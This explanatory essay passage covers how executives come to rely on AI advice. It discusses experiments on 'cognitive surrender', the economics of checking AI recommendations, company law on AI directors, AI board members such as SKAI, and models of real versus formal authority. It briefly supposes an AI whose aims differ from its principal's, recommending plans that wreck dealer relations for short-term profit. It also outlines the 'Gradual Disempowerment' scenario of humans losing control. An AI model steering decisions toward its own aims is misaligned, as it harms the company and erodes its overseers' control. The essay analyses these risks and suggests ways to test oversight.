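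Managers have similar faults without AI. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) found that managers at more than 6,000 firms forecast their own sales poorly and were too confident in the accuracy of their forecasts. If a manager and an AI are overconfident in the same direction, they will agree, and the manager may mistake this for confirmation.

NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* reports that leading models significantly outperformed experienced people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. The researchers collected the predictions before anyone knew the results, so the models could not have seen the answers. An investor who overrode the models' predictions in that contest would usually have done worse as a result.

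### Adopting the machine's answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from ordinary delegation, such as using a calculator for one step in one's own reasoning.

Participants received seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a washing machine and a hose might cost $1,100 together, with the machine costing $1,000 more than the hose. Many people say the hose costs $100, but the correct answer is $50.

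In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

People without the AI solved 46% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Those with access also rated their confidence higher, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

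The 80% figure overstates how often the AI changed people's minds, because the AI always gave the wrong answer that people tend to reach on their own, and some would have written $100 without asking it. The drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

Access to the AI also helped overall. If the AI was right half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles, five percentage points more than people without it. Access would have done more good than harm as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming people kept using it in the same way. Cognitive surrender can therefore improve overall results and still be dangerous when the AI is wrong.

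Pay and feedback helped people notice the AI's mistakes. In another experiment, with 450 online volunteers, half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the other group. But they solved only 46% of the puzzles when the AI was set to be wrong, compared with 64% on a puzzle they did without AI.

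*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. The experiment used questions that the AI would almost always get wrong, so it doesn't show whether the effect is as strong when the AI is usually right. The results suggest that the stakes help determine whether people replace their own judgment with advice or only take it into account.

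For an executive, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer. An executive who doesn't know how customers will react to a higher price can try it in one city first, but may skip that trial if AI supplies a plausible answer.

### Acceptance without better judgment

These experiments help explain how fluent advice could remove resistance without improving decisions. A conversational AI is easy to use, which matters to people who mainly want to save effort. Its users can also ask it to reconsider or rewrite an answer. This may give them the slight control that made people accept a statistical model, but neither that control nor the ease of use makes the answer more likely to be right.

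Fluent answers can also hide the mistakes that used to put people off. Participants in the 2015 experiments saw each forecast next to the true result. Someone who asks AI about a merger gets a clear explanation at once but may not learn for years whether it was correct. In the experiment with pay and feedback, people were about as confident when the AI was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right, although they rated their confidence before they saw the results.

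A company that measures success by how many managers follow the AI could therefore count it as progress when managers scrutinize its advice less. The third of executives in Charter's survey who trust AI over their own judgment may include some who have checked its record and others who just find it convincing.

### When following beats checking

Sometimes it is better to follow advice without checking it. Suppose the washing-machine company's AI recommends whether to renew suppliers' contracts. A planner can check each recommendation, which takes $300 of working time. The planner reverses 60% of the wrong recommendations, but also 2% of the right ones.

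Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right, *d* the share of its errors that the planner catches, *f* the share of right recommendations that the planner reverses, *L* the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile if

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *p* × *f* × *L* + *c*

The left side is the expected saving from catching the AI's errors, and the right side is the expected cost of the planner's own errors plus the time spent.

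| AI is right | Cost of a wrong decision | Expected cost of following | Expected cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $10,000 | $500 | $690 |
| 95% | $100,000 | $5,000 | $4,200 |
| 99% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $2,680 |

With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the planner should check only when a wrong decision would cost more than about $27,000. With one that is right 99% of the time, the planner should not check at all, because for every 10,000 recommendations the planner would correct 60 mistakes and introduce 198. Higher stakes would increase the net loss, because the planner's errors would cost more too. For this planner, checking does more harm than good once the AI is right more than about 97% of the time, even if checking is free.

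People who are worse at checking an AI's advice should stop checking it at a lower level of AI accuracy. With pay and feedback, Shaw and Nave's volunteers rejected 42% of the wrong advice and 8% of the right advice. At those rates, checking helps only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time, even if everyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. Without pay or feedback, the limit falls to about 62%.

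The calculation assumes that the company knows how often the AI is right on decisions of this kind, which requires a record of past recommendations and their results. It also assumes that every wrong decision costs the same. If one mistake could bankrupt the company, the president may reasonably pay for a check that loses money on average, but only if the check makes that mistake less likely.

The company can also save time by checking only some of the AI's answers, provided the AI flags questions it can't answer reliably. The time saved depends on how often it answers those questions without flagging them.

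Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 of the president's 100 questions. If the first guesses on 60% of the other 20, it gives 12 wrong answers and responds "I don't know" eight times, so about 87% of the answers it does give are right. If the second guesses on only 5% of them, it gives one wrong answer and responds "I don't know" 19 times, so about 99% are right.

The planner in the example should check every answer from the first model that is important enough to justify the time. With the second model, the planner should accept the answers and spend the time on the 19 questions it declined. Real models may also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly without guessing, so a company would have to test them on its own work to measure both this and how often they guess.

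### Students, volunteers and executives

Students and online volunteers are reasonable stand-ins for executives when researchers study habits that most people share. Executives have limited time, so they are probably at least as inclined to save effort. We also can't assume that intelligence would keep them from following bad advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often, but in the second, the scores did not predict whether people followed the AI.

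Students are less useful as stand-ins for executives because they lack executives' expertise. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on an algorithm's forecasts and performed worse as a result. An executive with thirty years in the business may resist a good sales forecast that a student would accept. The Harvard Business Review experiment recruited managers and executives, but it asked them to forecast Nvidia's share price, which was probably outside their specialty.

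The rewards also differed greatly between the field studies and the game. Recruiters and Zara's country managers often overrode advice in their paid jobs, whereas nearly all of Forgionne and Kohli's students followed the advice they got in a game. The advice and the tasks differed too, so we can't attribute the whole gap to having a real job.

The experiments are least useful for testing whether power and responsibility keep executives from delegating, because a volunteer who follows a wrong answer loses 20 cents and nobody else finds out. A company president who follows bad advice may have to explain a closed factory to the board, the workers and perhaps a court. That could make the president check the advice more carefully, refuse it altogether, or follow it so as to be able to blame the machine.

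## Legal responsibility, competition and who really decides

Shareholders can sue a company's directors, a risk that volunteers in an experiment don't face. But company law in the UK and in Delaware, the legal home of many large US companies, requires much less of directors than working out every decision themselves. If it did require that, legal responsibility would hold back delegation however capable AI became.

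### What the statutes require

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* makes a board of directors responsible for managing a company or directing its management. Section 141 requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being, so an AI cannot be a director. An AI also cannot sit on a committee that exercises the board's powers, because only directors can.

But the boards of large companies meet only occasionally and leave most decisions to officers such as the president. Section 142, which covers officers, does not repeat the natural-person requirement. It seems to be written for human officers, since it provides for their deaths, and an AI is not a person in law. Still, neither section stops the washing-machine company's board from letting software set production each week under an executive's supervision.

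Section 141 also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. Directors can also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the expert is competent in the subject and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. The section does not restrict how these people do their work, so a finance chief can present an AI-generated forecast.

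A director who privately asks a chatbot about a merger may have weaker legal protection, because a chatbot is not an officer, an employee or any other kind of person. This gives directors a legal reason to get AI analysis through staff, as many executives did with older systems for other reasons.

Delaware courts also defer to the business decisions of directors who act loyally and carefully, according to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*. They look mainly at how the directors reached a decision, and much less at the outcome. Suppose the washing-machine company's directors close a factory because AI forecasts low sales, and sales then recover. The directors are in a good legal position if the minutes show that they questioned the forecast and discussed alternatives.

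This could make directors more willing to consult AI but also reluctant to overrule it. Rejecting a recommendation is not a breach of duty, but anyone who sued the directors could use a written recommendation that turned out to be right. The worry about legal risk that executives reported to Capgemini could therefore sometimes lead them to defer to AI over their own judgment.

In the UK, section 155 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one human director. According to the Act's official notes, the other directors can be any legal person, including another company. Section 156A, added later, would make almost all non-human appointments void and a criminal offense, but by August 2026 the government had brought it into force only for specified purposes. Ministers can make exceptions to it only for a "person", so an AI would first need legal personhood.

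Section 173 of the *Companies Act 2006* comes closer to regulating whose analysis a director follows, because it requires directors to exercise independent judgment. According to the Act's official notes, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others unless the company's constitution authorizes it. A constitution can let directors delegate, as the draft model constitution for private companies did. The law firm RPC, in *Oscars 2026* (2026), adds that directors can rely on advice as long as they judge for themselves whether to follow it.

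That condition is hard to enforce. Two directors might each approve all 40 of an AI's recommendations in a year, one after reading every recommendation and testing its assumptions, the other without reading any. Only the first has exercised independent judgment, but the minutes would show 40 approvals for both. Someone would have to question the directors or read their emails to tell them apart.

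UK law recognizes that someone other than the appointed directors may control a company. A "shadow director" is a person whose instructions the directors usually follow, and section 170 of the Companies Act 2006 applies directors' duties to shadow directors as far as possible. An AI cannot be a shadow director because it is not a person. Directors who do whatever their AI recommends remain fully responsible for those decisions.

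Greater accuracy would not exempt AI from the ban on AI directors, because the law requires directors to be natural persons. Legislators could remove the ban, but they have little reason to hurry, because a company can already follow an AI's advice on almost everything.

### Two AIs in the boardroom

International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi investment group, announced in February 2024 that a system called Aiden Insight would join its board meetings. IHC (2024) described it as a non-voting observer that would analyze data, assess risks, support strategic planning and monitor compliance. After the first meeting, IHC credited Aiden with helping the board make well-informed decisions, though companies can be expected to praise their own new systems. A later press release carried by the business news site Zawya promoted Aiden's "360° dashboard", which resembles a 1980s executive information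 system (EIS).

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further by introducing a system called SKAI as a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights (*First in the Region*, 2025). *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine* (Marabai, 2025) reported that SKAI could vote on strategic and financial decisions. The system runs on a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008.

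SKAI has little formal power. The board has eight members, including SKAI, and decides by simple majority. If all eight vote, SKAI can at most turn a 4–3 majority into a tie. It can settle a question only if one other member is absent and the remaining six split evenly. The prime minister chairs the board, and the government, as sole shareholder, chooses its members.

The fund's documents also describe SKAI more modestly than the announcement did. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its 2025 sustainability report, lists SKAI as a member but counts only four independent directors, all of them human. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that SKAI took part in six of the seven board meetings held after its election. SKAI sat on neither the audit committee nor the committee for nominations and pay. According to the same report, the board uses AI to process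 information and prepare recommendations. The technology appendix in Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* calls SKAI a "new tool".

At its first meeting, SKAI seems mostly to have supplied figures of the kind a management information system could have produced in 1970. The office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan reported in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) that SKAI gave the board the total the fund had bought from domestic producers, which was 75% more than a year earlier.

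It is also unclear how much legal weight SKAI's vote carries. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) has published rules for the board of a clearing company that allow only individuals to be members. Samruk-Kazyna operates under its own law, so that restriction may not apply to it.

People still answer for the fund's results. On December 1, 2026, the fund got a new chief executive, and Kazakhstan's president criticized its bureaucracy and ineffective boards (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). He told the government to assess the performance of the fund's management board and the heads of its companies by the end of March 2027. The complaints were much older than SKAI, so this is not evidence that SKAI did badly.

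Preparing recommendations may matter more than voting on them. In 2025, 16 of the board's 21 meetings were "absentee" meetings, in which members vote without gathering. Members who vote on written papers depend heavily on the person or system that prepared them.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled this kind of influence in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A president who signs whatever the planning department proposes has formal authority but not real authority.

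In a simple version of their model, an executive has to choose among several projects, at least one of which would be disastrous. The executive finds out which project is best with probability *E*, and an adviser does so with probability *e*. An informed executive picks the project he or she prefers. An uninformed executive would rather do nothing than pick at random, but will accept the recommendation of an informed adviser, as long as their interests overlap enough. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The adviser therefore effectively decides in this share of cases:

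(1 − *E*) × *e*

Suppose the washing-machine company's AI is informed 90% of the time. The numbers below are illustrative. The last two rows show what the results are worth to the president if the president's own choice is always worth 100 and the AI's choice is worth either 90 or 30.

| | President informed 60% of the time | President informed 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| President effectively decides | 60% | 20% |
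| AI effectively decides | 36% | 72% |
| Nobody is informed | 4% | 8% |
| Average value if the AI's choice is worth 90 | 92.4 | 84.8 |
| Average value if the AI's choice is worth 30 | 70.8 | 41.6 |

The AI's share doubles from 36% to 72% although the president's formal authority has not changed and the AI is no better than before. The president may have become busier. The loss is 7.6 points if the AI's aims are close to the president's, which the time saved may justify, but 29.2 points if their aims are far apart. An AI with very different aims might, for example, maximize this year's profit by recommending plans that ruin the company's relations with its dealers.

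A better adviser also gives the executive less reason to become informed. Let *B* be the value to the executive of his or her own choice, and *α* the fraction of that value which the adviser's choice provides. Becoming informed gains the executive *B*, but the executive would have received *αB* anyway whenever the adviser was informed. The net gain is

(1 − *α* × *e*) × *B*

With *α* at 0.9, the president gains 0.55*B* from studying the question if the adviser is informed half the time, but only 0.19*B* if the adviser is informed 90% of the time. As the AI improves, the president therefore gains about two-thirds less from studying and will probably study less. The AI then decides more often, both because it knows more and because the president knows less.

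AI could also have the opposite effect. A president who asks it to explain the market, and not just to recommend a plan, can become informed in an hour instead of a week. The model does not predict which use will be more common. The experiments in which people used computer aids mainly to save effort suggest that many executives will ask only for the plan.

The model also assumes that executives know whether they are informed, but access to an unreliable AI can make people more confident, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A president made more confident in this way would report in a survey that the decision was his or her own.

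This makes some company targets hard to interpret. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a goal of making up to 70% of decisions with AI support within two years. That could mean people make those decisions with better information, or that they approve what the AI proposes.

### Keeping a person in charge of a better machine

A company might sensibly leave a person in charge even if an AI would choose better. Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans modeled this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), building on work by Aghion and Tirole. In their model, an organization can give the final say to a person or to an AI whose choices are closer to what the organization wants, but a person without the final say has less reason to gather information.

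Suppose a production manager can learn about next year's orders by visiting dealers. A manager who learns enough picks the best plan for the company 95% of the time, and one who does not learn enough follows the AI. If the AI has the final say, the manager stays in the office. The numbers are again made up:

| AI picks the best plan | Manager in charge learns enough | Result with the manager in charge | Result with the AI in charge |
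|---|---|---|---|
| 85% of the time | 60% of the time | 91% | 85% |
| 90% of the time | 20% of the time | 91% | 90% |
| 99% of the time | 20% of the time | 98% | 99% |

In the first row, the company does better with the manager in charge, because the visits to dealers add something the AI lacks. In the second row, the company pays for a better AI and gains nothing, because the manager now relies on it and visits fewer dealers. Athey and colleagues show that a company that wants people to make an effort may therefore invest less in the AI's reliability. It may even prefer a biased AI, since a manager who dislikes the AI's choices has a reason to investigate.

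By the third row, the manager's contribution no longer makes up for the manager's mistakes. This reason for keeping people in charge therefore weakens as AI improves or gets the dealers' information for itself. It should last longest where people will tell a manager things that they would not tell a machine. Companies can also motivate managers in other ways, such as paying them for useful information and letting the AI decide. The argument is purely theoretical, so a company would need to check whether its managers learn more when they have the final say.

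### Two forecasts about competition

A company's reasons for keeping people in charge may not matter if its competitors do better with AI in charge. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made this argument about society as a whole in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think people could lose control without any AI seizing power, as AI replaces them in many small steps that each make sense. Companies and governments have served people partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and an organization that insists on human control falls behind.

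Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they expect to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In their view, competition favors companies that keep control of their AI, because a company loses money if its AI keeps making mistakes.

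They also made the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. By summer 2026, the best bots had caught up with professional forecasters on a broader mix of questions. Matching them does not refute the prediction, but the trend is against it.

Competition pushes people out of some decisions more strongly than others. If the president takes two days to approve an annual production plan, a rival that skips this step gains only two days a year. But if the company changes 10,000 spare-parts prices every night and someone spends a minute approving each one, it needs about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Competition will end human approval of the prices long before it affects approval of the annual plan.

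Stock trading firms compete in fractions of a second, so nobody approves each trade. In August 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The firm was still responsible for the loss. Exchanges and regulators have not brought back human approval for every trade, but they rely on controls such as order limits and automatic halts, the kind of supervision Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

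A rival can also gain if human approval makes decisions worse. A competitor of the car-parts retailer described earlier would have had an advantage if it had used the same tool and overridden it less often. For an annual plan, this pressure could be much stronger than the pressure to save two days. It would also be harder for the company to notice, because a single bad year has many possible causes.

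### How fast factories changed

Erik Brynjolfsson and Kristina McElheran have some of the best evidence on how fast competition changes decision making. In *The Rapid Adoption of Data-Driven Decision-Making* (2016), they used a US Census Bureau survey to show that the share of manufacturing plants that collected a lot of data and relied heavily on it for decisions rose from 11% in 2005 to 30% in 2010. Managers recalled the 2005 figures in the later survey, so the increase is approximate.

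This is fast compared with electric motors, but 70% of plants still had not made the change by 2010. If adoption had followed a standard S-shaped curve, it would have reached 90% in about 2022, 17 years after the first figure. Larger plants and those with more computing equipment and better-educated workers were more likely to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this unevenness, because data is of little use to a plant without the people and equipment to act on it.

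The slow adopters apparently gave up a benefit. In *Data in Action* (2016), Brynjolfsson and McElheran studied more than 18,000 plants and found that later adopters produced about 3% more value than non-adopters, after allowing for differences in labor, equipment and other inputs. The improvement came only after adoption, which suggests that adoption caused it.

A 3% gain can be large for the owner. If a plant adds $100 million of value and keeps $10 million of it as profit, 3% more value from the same workers and machines raises profit to $13 million. Most plants went without that gain for years and many survived, so competition was not forcing everyone to change quickly. The advantage also shrank over time.

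The data is weaker evidence on whether competition pushes people out of decisions, because people at these plants still made the decisions. In some industries, the gains seemed larger where plants let frontline workers make some decisions. Better data changed how people decided, and perhaps which people decided, but the plants still needed them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues are writing about machines that can run a factory without people.

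AI may also spread faster than data-driven management did, because a company can start using a general-purpose assistant without first installing sensors and databases. The share of British executives who did not use AI fell by almost half during 2025. But the two rates of adoption aren't directly comparable, because an executive who starts asking an AI questions has changed much less than a factory that reorganizes its decisions around data.

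Both forecasts could be right about the same company. Its directors and president might keep every formal power for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, while the share of decisions they effectively make falls from 60% to 20%. Surveys and board minutes would still show people in control.

A company could test how often its president's decisions are informed by putting a few deliberately flawed plans among the AI's recommendations and withdrawing them before anyone acted on them. A president who catches 12 out of 20 is informed about 60% of the time, at least about flaws of that kind. The board would have to run the test, since few presidents would volunteer for it.
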